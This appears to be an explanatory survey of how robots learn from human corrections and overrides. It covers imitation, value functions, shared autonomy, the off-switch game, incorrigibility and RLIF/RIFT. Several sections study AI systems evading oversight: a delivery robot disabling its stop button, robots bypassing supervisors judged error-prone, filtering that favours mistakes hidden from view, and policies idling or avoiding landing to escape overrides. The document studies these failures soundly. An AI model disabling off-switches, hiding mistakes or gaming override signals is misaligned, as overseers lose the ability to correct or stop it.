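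Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π\*0.6* (2025), a blog post by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, reports that with demonstrations alone it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. The company found that corrections helped with obvious mistakes but could not make a robot fast and consistent.

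The accompanying paper, by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), describes how the company trained the π\*0.6 model on demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts together. The robot first practises a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes. The researchers then train a value function to predict the number of steps left until success, counted as a negative number, with a large penalty for failure. From this they calculate the "advantage" of each action:

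advantage = reward over the next n steps + value after n steps − value now

The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. Suppose the value function estimates that the robot is 100 steps from finishing and, 10 steps later, 85 steps away. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, so the robot is progressing faster than expected. If it instead drops the object during those 10 steps and ends up 130 steps away, the advantage is −40.

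The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. In operation, the software always supplies the "positive" label, so the policy produces the kind of action that followed that label in training. The robot's mistakes therefore serve as examples of what not to do.

The software makes an exception for corrections, always labeling them positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but acknowledge that even expert operators cannot guarantee consistent quality. In this part of the method, π\*0.6 imitates people without checking the quality of their corrections, as HG-DAgger does.

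Practice on the robot more than doubled the model's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate, compared with training only on demonstrations for each task. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

The corrections' contribution is harder to tell because the main comparisons don't include the same task trained with and without them. For assembling boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and output per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second. But output per hour also rose by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robots trained without any corrections. In a stricter folding test, where the collar had to face up, the policy reached 97% success, also without corrections.

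The company's next model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*, extends the use of labels. Its training data include human takeovers, failed attempts and the practice runs of π\*0.6. Labels give each attempt's speed and its quality from 1 to 5, and mark the stretches that contain a mistake. In operation, the software sets the labels to high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. The single model matched the separately trained versions of π\*0.6 on the tasks they were trained for, and was faster at laundry and boxes. Removing either the labels or the data from earlier robots' attempts made it perform worse.

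According to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), other companies have been able to train Physical Intelligence's latest models on their own data through a test service since October 2026. The models' designers therefore no longer control how carefully someone corrects the robot or labels the result.

### What a copied correction leaves out

A correction shows what to do once things have gone wrong. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. Braking gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it would need 80 metres to stop. The software instead keeps its speed until 26 metres are left, when the supervisor brakes as hard as possible, at 8 metres per second squared. The car stops one metre from the lorry.

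HG-DAgger adds only the hard braking to the data. IWR also copies the approach at full speed, with a low weight. A two-second window like the one in Sirius removes the stretch from 66 to 26 metres but leaves the one from 80 to 66 metres, where the car should already have been slowing down. Expert Intervention Learning can mark the fast approach as bad if its window reaches back far enough. But this record contains no example of gentle braking at 80 metres, so every method needs another source for that behaviour, such as the original demonstrations.

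After retraining, the car may brake hard by itself at 26 metres. Another round of takeovers improves its braking only if the supervisor now steps in earlier. A supervisor who has learned that the car will stop in time may not step in at all, and then the late braking enters the data as acceptable driving.

The company's blog post describes the same problem with an espresso machine. A robot that picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle struggles to insert it. An operator who takes over during the insertion shows the robot how to rescue a bad grip, not how to grip properly. A value function can in principle trace the difficulty back to the grip, which is one reason Amin and colleagues add reinforcement learning to the corrections.

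Corrections can also be poor examples. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people acted worse when correcting a robot than when demonstrating the whole task. A weight of 10 multiplies the influence of their clumsy actions along with the good ones. Luo and colleagues' method learns from the moment of the takeover instead of copying the person.

A good correction may still follow a different strategy from the robot's. If the policy passes an obstacle on the right and the person steers left, a network trained on squared distance can learn the average of the two, which goes straight into the obstacle. Liu and colleagues use a network that can represent several possible actions, so it doesn't average them. But the network could still start on one side and switch to the other. Ai and colleagues found that even a large model blends strategies if it trains on mixed data without labels. Their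 labels separate fast attempts from slow ones and good from bad, but two equally good routes can have the same labels.

Finally, the person may react to something the policy cannot detect, like the van at the delivery robot's crossing. If a driver brakes because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the training data show a car braking on an empty road for no apparent reason.

### Why imitation gives no direct reward for avoiding or provoking overrides

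The loss function above has no term for whether an override happens next. It compares the policy's action with the recorded one at each step, and the record is fixed during training. If an action led to a takeover five steps later, the takeover does not affect how that action is scored, whereas with a value function it would. The policy therefore cannot lower its loss by causing more or fewer overrides.

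Suppose the delivery robot at the fork treats each stop at the crossing as a correction to copy. It still takes the short route and doesn't press the button that disables the stop, because nobody has demonstrated the long route or pressing the button. Only its behaviour at the crossing changes. If its camera shows the pedestrians who caused the stops, it can learn to wait for them. If the camera doesn't show them, the robot sees the same scene whether the supervisor stops it or not. HG-DAgger, which keeps only the stops, would then teach it to halt there every time unless the original demonstrations outweigh them. IWR would teach it to halt almost every time. If takeovers are 5% of all the data, each stop counts 19 times as much as a run in which the robot continued, so with equal numbers of both at the crossing, the robot would halt there about 95% of the time.

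A robot that learns to halt by imitating its supervisor gives the supervisor less reason to stop it. Overrides become less frequent, although the robot may deliver fewer parcels than before. Imitation can therefore change how often people intervene, even if the robot has no incentive to reduce overrides.

Over several rounds of training, the choice of data can also act somewhat like a reward. Sirius deletes what the robot did just before each takeover and keeps what it did when nobody intervened. If the robot makes one kind of mistake in full view and another behind a cupboard door, the operator catches only the first. The second stays in the data, and the next policy copies it. Repeated filtering therefore favours mistakes that people miss, even though no single round rewards the robot for escaping notice. Mandlekar and colleagues explicitly connect data selection to reinforcement learning.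 They describe the takeover signal as an implicit reward function, and the person as selecting data so that training on it raises a lower bound on the reward.

Mandlekar and colleagues keep the robot's own steps in the training data, partly because these lead the new policy back to places where people have intervened before and where it now has examples to follow. This works if the policy has learned the correction; otherwise the robot gets into the same difficulty and a person has to intervene again.

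In the published tests, overrides mostly became rarer. The share of steps under human control fell over successive rounds in all four Sirius tasks, while the robots' success rate without help rose. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures automatically, reports a drop of 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA had more room to improve, because it rewinds the robot after a failure and so needed more human help in the first round. Weave, a company that folds laundry, uses Physical Intelligence's models. Physical Intelligence reported that including Weave's data in the initial training halved the number of interventions per load. Repeated missed grasps fell by 42%, which is better evidence of improvement than the number of interventions alone.

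A robot lacks a direct incentive to seek help only when it learns purely by imitation. The value function of π\*0.6 learns from attempts in which people helped. If an operator quickly repairs a mistake, the robot's action just before the takeover can receive a positive advantage, because the attempt made good progress over the next few steps. Amin and colleagues do not report that their robots learned to seek help, but a designer who combines corrections with a task reward has to check for it.

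## Inferring what the person wants from an override

When a person pushes down on a robot arm carrying a cup, a robot that copies the push learns to move down the next time it is in the same position. The person may have wanted something more general, such as keeping the cup low all the way to the table. A robot that infers this can keep the cup low even in positions where nobody has pushed the arm.

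Conventional controllers learn nothing from a person's push. Under impedance control, the most common method for robots that people touch, the arm behaves as though a spring held it to its planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argues that people usually push because the robot is doing something wrong, in which case the plan itself needs to change.

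### From a push to an objective

Their robot scores each path by its features, such as the cup's height above the table and its tilt:

reward = θ · Φ(path) − λ × (size of the push)²

Φ(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, and θ lists how much each feature matters to the person. The robot doesn't know θ. The last term penalizes human effort, so that the robot has no reason to rely on people to move it.

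The robot assumes that people tend to choose pushes that lead to high reward:

P(push | situation, θ) ∝ exp( Q(situation, robot's action + push; θ) )

Calculating Q for every possible θ would take too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore bend the planned path in the direction of the push and treat the result as the path the person wanted:

P(bent path | planned path, θ) ∝ exp( θ · Φ(bent path) − λ × (distance between the paths)² )

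Combined with a starting guess about θ, this gives a simple approximate update:

new θ = old θ + α × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

The constant α sets the size of the step. If a push reduces a feature, the weight of that feature falls.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planned path has ten points, each half a metre above the table, so its total height is 5.0. The robot's weight on height is 0, which means that height doesn't matter. Someone pushes the arm down, and the bent path has a total height of 3.8. With α = 0.5,

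new weight on height = 0 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 5.0) = −0.6

The robot then plans again. Suppose it can take a direct path with a total height of 5.0 and a length penalty of 1.0, or a longer path with a total height of 2.0 and a length penalty of 1.5. Before the push, the direct path scored −1.0 and the longer one −1.5. Now they score −4.0 and −2.7, so the robot takes the longer path, which is lower than the one the person pushed it onto.

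Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the arm learned from their pushes, they pushed less hard and for less time than with impedance control, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. They also rated both versions on seven-point scales, where higher is better.

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
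| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Only the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. But the study's conditions favoured the method, because all the participants had technical backgrounds, the researchers showed them the path to aim for, and the robot already had the relevant feature in its list.

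People also push imprecisely. If the downward push tips the cup and raises its total tilt by 0.4, the same update moves a weight of −1 on tilt to −0.8, so the robot becomes less careful about spilling. In their longer paper on the method, Losey and colleagues limit this unintended learning by updating only the feature the person most likely meant to correct.

Since pushes carry information, a robot that planned perfectly under uncertainty might sometimes gain by acting in ways that prompt them. The approximation used by Bajcsy and colleagues removes this incentive because the robot plans as if it will know θ at the next step, and so assigns no value to gathering information.

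### Sharing the controls while guessing the goal

The arm with the cup already had its destination and had to infer only how the person wanted it to get there. In shared autonomy, the robot often has to infer the destination too. For example, a person may use a joystick to steer an arm towards a table that holds a cup, a canteen and a block, and the robot has to infer which object they want from the joystick movements alone.

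In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) have the robot predict the goal, work out its own command for reaching it, and blend that with the person's command. They conclude from a user study that the robot's share should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, give the measure of confidence from these experiments:

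confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the nearest target, and D is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm.

This robot helps only once it is close to something. Javdani and colleagues wanted help from the start, even when the goal is unclear. Their robot keeps a probability for each goal and picks the action with the lowest average remaining cost:

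average cost of an action = Σ P(goal | the person's inputs so far) × cost of the action for that goal

Suppose the cup is ahead on the left and the canteen ahead on the right. Moving forward leaves a penalty of 4 for either goal, while veering left leaves 3 for the cup and 7 for the canteen. If the cup is 60% likely to be the goal, veering left leaves an average penalty of 4.6, so the robot moves forward. At 90%, the average falls to 3.4, so the robot veers left.

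Ten people with experience in robotics used both systems to grasp three objects. They were faster and used the joysticks less with Javdani and colleagues' method, but they tended to prefer blending. The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), although with ten people this could be chance. Participants felt less in control with the new method, and those who preferred blending had often steered against the robot's help. Such steering is also a kind of override, and it suggests that the robot misjudged how they wanted to reach the object, even when it had identified the right object.

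Newer methods try to learn when to help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, which trains the estimate of the person's goal and the amount of assistance together. Unhelpful assistance therefore also changes how the system estimates goals. When the goal was very uncertain, BRACE improved completion time by 23% compared with methods that handle the two steps separately.

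### When the robot is confident of the wrong goal

Blending can leave a person unable to correct the robot. Suppose the robot is confident that the goal is the canteen on the right, and its share of control is 0.8. It commands a speed of 0.5 to the right, and the person pushes the joystick fully left, for a speed of 1:

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the right

The blending rule in *BlenDAgger* gives the person more control when their command disagrees with the robot's. This is meant to stop the arm from continuing to move towards the wrong object.

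The robot's own movements can also make it more confident about what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues warn that some predictors use only the arm's starting and current positions. If the robot has moved the arm towards the canteen, such a predictor counts that movement as evidence that the person wants the canteen. Suppose the predictor initially gives the canteen a 60% probability of being the goal, and each movement towards it is twice as likely if it is the goal. After three movements, the odds have risen from 1.5 to 12, or a probability of 92%, even if the person has not touched the joystick. Javdani and colleagues therefore calculate the probabilities from the person's inputs alone.

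A person has to notice a robot's mistake before they can correct it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that when two objects lie in roughly the same direction, a robot arm's efficient help looks the same for both, so users discover that it has guessed the wrong object only after it has gone well off course. In the paper's method, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the object it has chosen, which lets people correct it sooner.

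The right goal may also be missing from the robot's list, and Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability among the wrong ones. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a system by Zurek and colleagues that checks whether any goal on its list can explain the user's behaviour, and returns control if none can. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter, which maintains a changing set of candidate goals and gives more weight to those that fit the evidence. Eleven of the 12 participants in its study preferred this method to direct control and to two other forms of assistance. They complained that one of those two resisted their inputs and that the other kept interrupting with the wrong goal.

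### The off-switch game

A robot steers against the joystick because of how its designer combined two commands, but a more capable robot might itself choose whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses that choice. The robot has an action in mind and can carry it out immediately, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action is.

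Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. A perfect supervisor allows it only when it is worth +10. A less reliable one chooses wrongly with probability *e* in either case.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If it is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait for a perfect supervisor | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for a supervisor who errs | 10 × (1 − e) | −20 × e | 8 − 12e |
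| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does better by waiting as long as *e* is below one third. Above that, it gains by bypassing the person.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the value gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might make a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

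A more realistic supervisor makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the supervisor wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time and allows the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 5.4, still more than 4. With β = 20, the error rates are 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth only 3.9.

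The game also explains why the delivery robot at the fork learned to disable its stop button. The robot treated stops as bad luck, so disabling the button raised its reward to 9. If it instead assumes that a fraction *q* of the stopped runs would have ended in an accident worth −20, disabling the button is worth 9 − 15*q*. Once *q* exceeds one fifth, this is less than the 6 it can earn on the long route, so the robot leaves the button alone. Unlike a safely interruptible robot, it has a positive reason to keep the button working.

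That reason weakens as the robot learns. If experience raises the probability that the action is good from 0.8 to 0.98, acting immediately is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.8 − 10.2e. The robot then gains by bypassing anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time. Real supervisors can easily err more often than that, as people did when they needlessly corrected the better robot in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting study.

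Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that keeping the robot artificially unsure makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. If our robot could disable the switch and then find out for itself whether the action was good, with a penalty of 1, its payoff would be 7. It would then bypass any supervisor who errs more than one time in twelve.

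### Obedience when the robot has the wrong model

The person in the off-switch game makes a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that receives a series of orders, learns from them what the person wants, and can follow each order or do something else. The researchers point out that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child accidentally switch on manual driving.

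If a robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants works at least as well on average as always obeying, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they should have, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots that lacked features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, if a robot knows about speed and path length but not fragility, an order to take a slow detour around a vase looks like a mistake to the robot.

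They propose a trial period to catch this. The robot obeys its first orders (ten in their simulation) and checks after each one whether any preferences its model can represent would make that order the best choice. If there are often none, the robot continues to obey. This improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not worsen the others' results in the long run.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply a similar check to each push on a robot arm. They ask how efficiently the push achieved the changes that the robot can measure:

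confidence = k / [2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest push with the same effect²)]

Here *k* is the number of joint forces the person can affect. For example, let *k* = 7 and λ = 1, and suppose that a downward push of 3 units would have lowered the cup by the observed amount. If the person pushed with 3.1 units, confidence is 5.7. If they pushed with 5 units, mostly sideways, confidence is 0.2, and they were probably trying to change something the robot doesn't know about.

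From this confidence and the size of the change, the robot estimates the probability *p* that its features can explain the push, and scales the update accordingly:

new θ = old θ + α × p × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

In the cup example, p = 0.1 would change the weight on height from 0 to −0.06 instead of −0.6.

In a study with 12 participants, this method reduced unintended learning when people corrected something outside the robot's list of features, and made no significant difference when they corrected a listed feature. The robot still can't learn the missing feature, and participants did not rate it as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

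The check can also fail. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate moving a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature the robot lacked. Some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. A longer list of features makes such coincidences more likely, because almost any movement will fit at least one feature. This complicates the advice from Milli and colleagues to include too many features rather than too few.

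The method also cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if a learner has to rank all policies correctly, the usual model of noisy choice tolerates a wrong noise level but no other error. People who supervise robots depart from that model in other ways, such as reacting late and responding to a lack of progress over several steps.

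### Errors that uncertainty does not cover

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results protect people only if the programmers have described the robot's uncertainty correctly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) In one of Carey's examples, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the software values the bad outcome at +54.

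The faulty robot is still uncertain about the value of the risky action, but it considers only 2 and 54 possible. Both are better than the safe action and better than shutting down, so it takes the risk whatever the person orders. The bad outcome follows in 5% of all cases and loses the person 2.5 on average, which is more than they can gain in the other cases. Milli and colleagues' trial period may not help either. If the software confuses a good action with a bad one, it can predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong action.

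Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders solves the problem in the first example. The person orders the safe action, shuts down any robot that disobeys, and earns 0.9 on average. Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the place where shutdown is possible. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make it shut down even when it is working properly, and compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down fails if avoiding the button brings any extra benefit.

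Carey chose these numbers to illustrate the point, so they don't show how common such errors are. But an off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, so a guarantee that assumes they haven't is of limited use. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove it, and thinks this is feasible within the same framework.

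Later work has kept the basic result and relaxed other assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot uses a machine learning model to estimate the person's preferences from what they communicate. It never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if its model includes uncertainty. The paper therefore warns against models that give a single best estimate.

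*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who cannot see everything. Even a rational supervisor can make a bad decision with too little information. Suppose the action from the earlier example has only a 60% chance of being good. It is worth −2 on average, so a supervisor who can't see which case applies will refuse it. A robot that can see the action is good would gain 10 by going ahead without asking. If the robot proposes only good actions and the supervisor knows this, the supervisor can safely approve every proposal, but then the robot is making all the decisions.

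## Learning from overrides as penalties

A robot can treat each override as a bad result and look for behaviour that leads to fewer of them. This approach uses only the moment at which the person stepped in. It is simpler than inferring what the person wants, which requires a list of things people might care about and a model of how they choose.

The approach relies on people being better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. A passenger who has never driven can tell that a car is about to hit the kerb. In the human study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections were often poor. Poor corrections impair learning in a robot that copies them, but have much less effect on one that learns only from when people intervene.

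### A car rewarded for distance

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The neural network started with random settings. It received the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and controlled the steering and the target speed. Its reward was forward speed. Each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, and the driver then returned the car to the middle of the lane for the next attempt.

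This reward contains no explicit penalty. A takeover means the car gets no reward for the distance it would otherwise have covered, so situations that usually lead to a takeover get a low value.

| Policy | Training | Metres per takeover | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 23 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 attempts, 37 minutes | 143 | 1 |
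| Learned from compressed images | 11 attempts, 15 minutes | No takeover | 0 |

The most successful version drove only 195.5 metres in training, less than the length of the road. But these are the best results for each method, and a single clean run of 250 metres is weak evidence, as is Tesla's 12-mile trip without a disengagement.

The researchers also gave the safety driver an "undo" command, which deleted an attempt and restored the network to its earlier state. The driver used it when an attempt ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another motorist wanting to use the road. The delivery robot's supervisor could use such a command after stopping the robot for pedestrians, so the robot would not learn to avoid the short route.

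Kendall and colleagues warned that a car trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK, which cross oncoming traffic. It could keep collecting reward by turning only left and circling the same block. They also expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved. At the rate Waymo reported for 2025, a car would get one such signal every 19,234 miles. By December 2019, Wayve, the company behind the experiment, had turned to copying human driving, according to its blog (Wayve, 2019).

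### How RLIF works

Distance is a reasonable measure of progress for a car, but many robot tasks have no such measure. It is hard to write a formula for how well an arm has unfolded a cloth, for example. The method of Luo and colleagues, RLIF, therefore uses no task reward at all:

1. Put a few demonstrations into the training data, with a reward of 0 for every step.
2. Let the policy control the robot while a person watches, takes over when they see fit, and hands back control.
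3. Give the step just before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0.
4. Add all the steps to the data, including those under human control, train the policy with off-policy reinforcement learning, and repeat from step 2.

The learning has to be off-policy because the data come from demonstrations, earlier versions of the policy and the person.

The robot in the earlier example grips a cup badly and gets a penalty for lowering it to the table, which was its only sensible action. Luo and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so the bad grip nine steps earlier gets a value of about −0.91. A good grip, after which nobody steps in, has a value near 0, so the policy learns to grip the cup properly. The misplaced penalty does little harm if every action leads to a takeover once the cup is slipping.

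The person's actions go into the data as experience, but the policy does not have to copy them. If the robot finds a better way to avoid takeovers, it can use that instead.

Luo and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(J, C) + δε / (1 − γ)

C is the shortfall of the person's own control. J is the shortfall of the policy the person judges the robot against. The person tolerates actions whose value is up to δ below that standard, and ε measures how often the robot's actions differ from the person's or the standard's. The corresponding limit for DAgger has C where RLIF's has min(J, C). If someone judges like a policy 5 points below the best but controls the robot like one 60 points below, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 60 for DAgger.

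### Results with weak experts

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who were bad at the task. The table shows the results for the weakest expert on each task. Scores on the pen task are success rates in per cent. On the other two tasks, 100 is the score of a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger | RLIF, random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
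| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 | 28 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 | 19 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 | 75 |

RLIF far outperformed its teachers, while the imitation methods mostly performed about as well as the teachers did. With the best expert on the pen task, RLIF had a smaller lead, reaching 88% compared with 78% for DAgger and 73% for HG-DAgger.

But RLIF also had a better-informed supervisor. Its simulated supervisor stepped in when a skilled value function rated the robot's action well below the expert's. In the two DAgger columns, the supervisor stepped in when the robot's action differed too much from the weak expert's, even if the robot's was better. The comparison therefore mixes two advantages: better information about mistakes and better use of that information.

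They also tested how much the supervisor's judgement matters. With the weak expert on the walking task, RLIF scored 103 when the value function behind the overrides came from a skilled policy, 67 when it came from a mediocre one, and 34 when it came from a poor one. So RLIF can tolerate bad corrections, but it needs a supervisor who can recognise a mistake.

When all the methods received random overrides, RLIF lost most of its advantage. On average across three levels of expert, it did worse than both imitation methods on the pen task, matched HG-DAgger at walking, and stayed ahead at hopping. Random penalties don't indicate how good an action is, so RLIF's success at hopping probably came from the demonstrations and the expert's actions in its data.

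### Results on real robots

Using RLIF with a human operator, a real robot arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, or about 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test attempts, though that is too few to rule out occasional failures. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

Other researchers have had less success with RLIF. Zhang and colleagues found that it performed poorly at inserting a USB plug with a real arm, and suspect that the operator reacted late or inaccurately because the view was partly blocked. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated arms, RLIF failed to learn within the allotted steps, while HG-DAgger made some progress. A reinforcement learning method that did have a task reward also failed, so the training may have been too short for reinforcement learning. Both groups were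 also comparing RLIF with their own methods.

One possible improvement is to spread the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL* subtracts a penalty from each of the last few steps before a takeover:

new reward = task reward − λ × ρⁱ

Here i counts backwards from the takeover, starting at 0. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the penalties for the last three steps, counting back, are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Earlier steps get smaller penalties because they are less certain to have caused the takeover. The method penalises only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

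*Res-HIL* also copies the person's corrections. In tests on a real robot arm, this copying was critical to performance, while the penalty mainly made training more efficient. This suggests that when the operator is competent, the timing of an override can usefully supplement the correction but not fully replace it.

### Why avoiding overrides may not be enough

Suppose the delivery robot's long route is closed, and its only reward signal is the penalty for overrides. The supervisor stops half the runs on the short route, so the average penalty for a run is 0.5. Standing still brings no penalty, so the robot learns to stand still. If the long route is open, taking it also brings no penalty, but the robot has no reason to prefer it to standing still.

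Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse this problem in general. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(situation s and action a at step t)

If the supervisor steps in with probability φ(s, a), the policy's override rate is

override rate = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

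where the sum runs over all situations and actions. We can picture every policy as a point whose coordinates are its values of d. Together, the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, like a cut gemstone but with many more dimensions. Because the override rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, the policies with the lowest rate form one face of this solid. That face may be a single corner, in which case the overrides determine the behaviour completely, or it may be large and contain many different policies.

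The informativeness of the overrides depends on how much the policies on that face differ in the true task reward, r\*:

spread = the largest value of Σ [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] × r\*(s, a)

where d and d′ can be any two policies with the lowest possible override rate. A small spread means highly informative overrides, because any policy that avoids them does about equally well at the task.

We can treat each of the delivery robot's runs as a single step. When the long route is open, the robot gets the fewest overrides by taking it, standing still, or mixing the two. Taking the long route earns a true reward of 6 and standing still earns 0, so the spread is 6. If the supervisor also steps in whenever the robot stands idle, only always taking the long route gets the fewest overrides, and the spread is 0.

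However, the spread can be small even when every policy with the lowest override rate is bad. If the long route is closed and nobody objects to idleness, standing still is the only policy that avoids overrides. The spread is again 0, so the overrides count as perfectly informative even though the robot delivers nothing. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the spread is small, every policy with the lowest override rate is nearly as good as the best such policy. This result is useful only if at least one good policy has that lowest rate.

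### Which supervisors leave room for idleness

RLIF's simulated supervisors compare the value of single actions, so they can miss idleness unless they are strict. Suppose completing a task is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting one step reduces the value to 9.9. A supervisor that tolerates a gap of 0.2 will not intervene at that step or any later one, so the robot can wait forever.

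RLIF's theoretical limit allows for this. If the robot acts differently from the supervisor in every situation, ε is 1 and the last term is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which is more than the whole task is worth.

The human supervisors in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues stepped in when progress stalled, so they would probably have overridden a robot that kept waiting. If so, real people's overrides may be more informative about unfinished tasks than a lenient simulated supervisor's, even though people time them less precisely. Kendall and colleagues also found in simulation that ending attempts conservatively led to better policies.

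People may also be strict only where they see danger. Pronovost and colleagues tested this case with a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stepped in only if it descended too quickly near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being overridden by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

The lander's behaviour also varied greatly between training runs, because the reward did not favour one way of avoiding the ground over another. In a simulated running task with a different type of supervisor, RLIF's agent bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

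### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy Pronovost and colleagues propose is called RIFT, short for residual intervention fine-tuning. It starts from an earlier policy, π₀, which might come from imitating demonstrations and already does part of the task. RIFT then looks for the policy π that maximises

expected total of γᵗ × [ −φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π, π₀) ]

The first term penalizes overrides. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's choices in a situation differ from the earlier policy's, and is 0 if they are the same. The weight ω sets how much this difference counts. Most of the lander experiments used ω = 0.001, so avoiding overrides took priority, and the earlier policy mattered mainly for choosing between behaviours that avoid them equally well.

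For a single choice, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Suppose the delivery robot's earlier policy takes the short route 50% of the time, takes the long route 40% of the time, and stands still the remaining 10%. With ω = 0.1, its preference for the short route is multiplied by exp(−5), which makes it about 150 times smaller. The table compares the result with RLIF, whose learning algorithm favours variety and so treats the long route and standing still alike.

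| Policy | Short route | Long route | Standing still | Overrides per run | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| RLIF | Under 1% | 50% | 50% | Under 0.01 | 3.0 |
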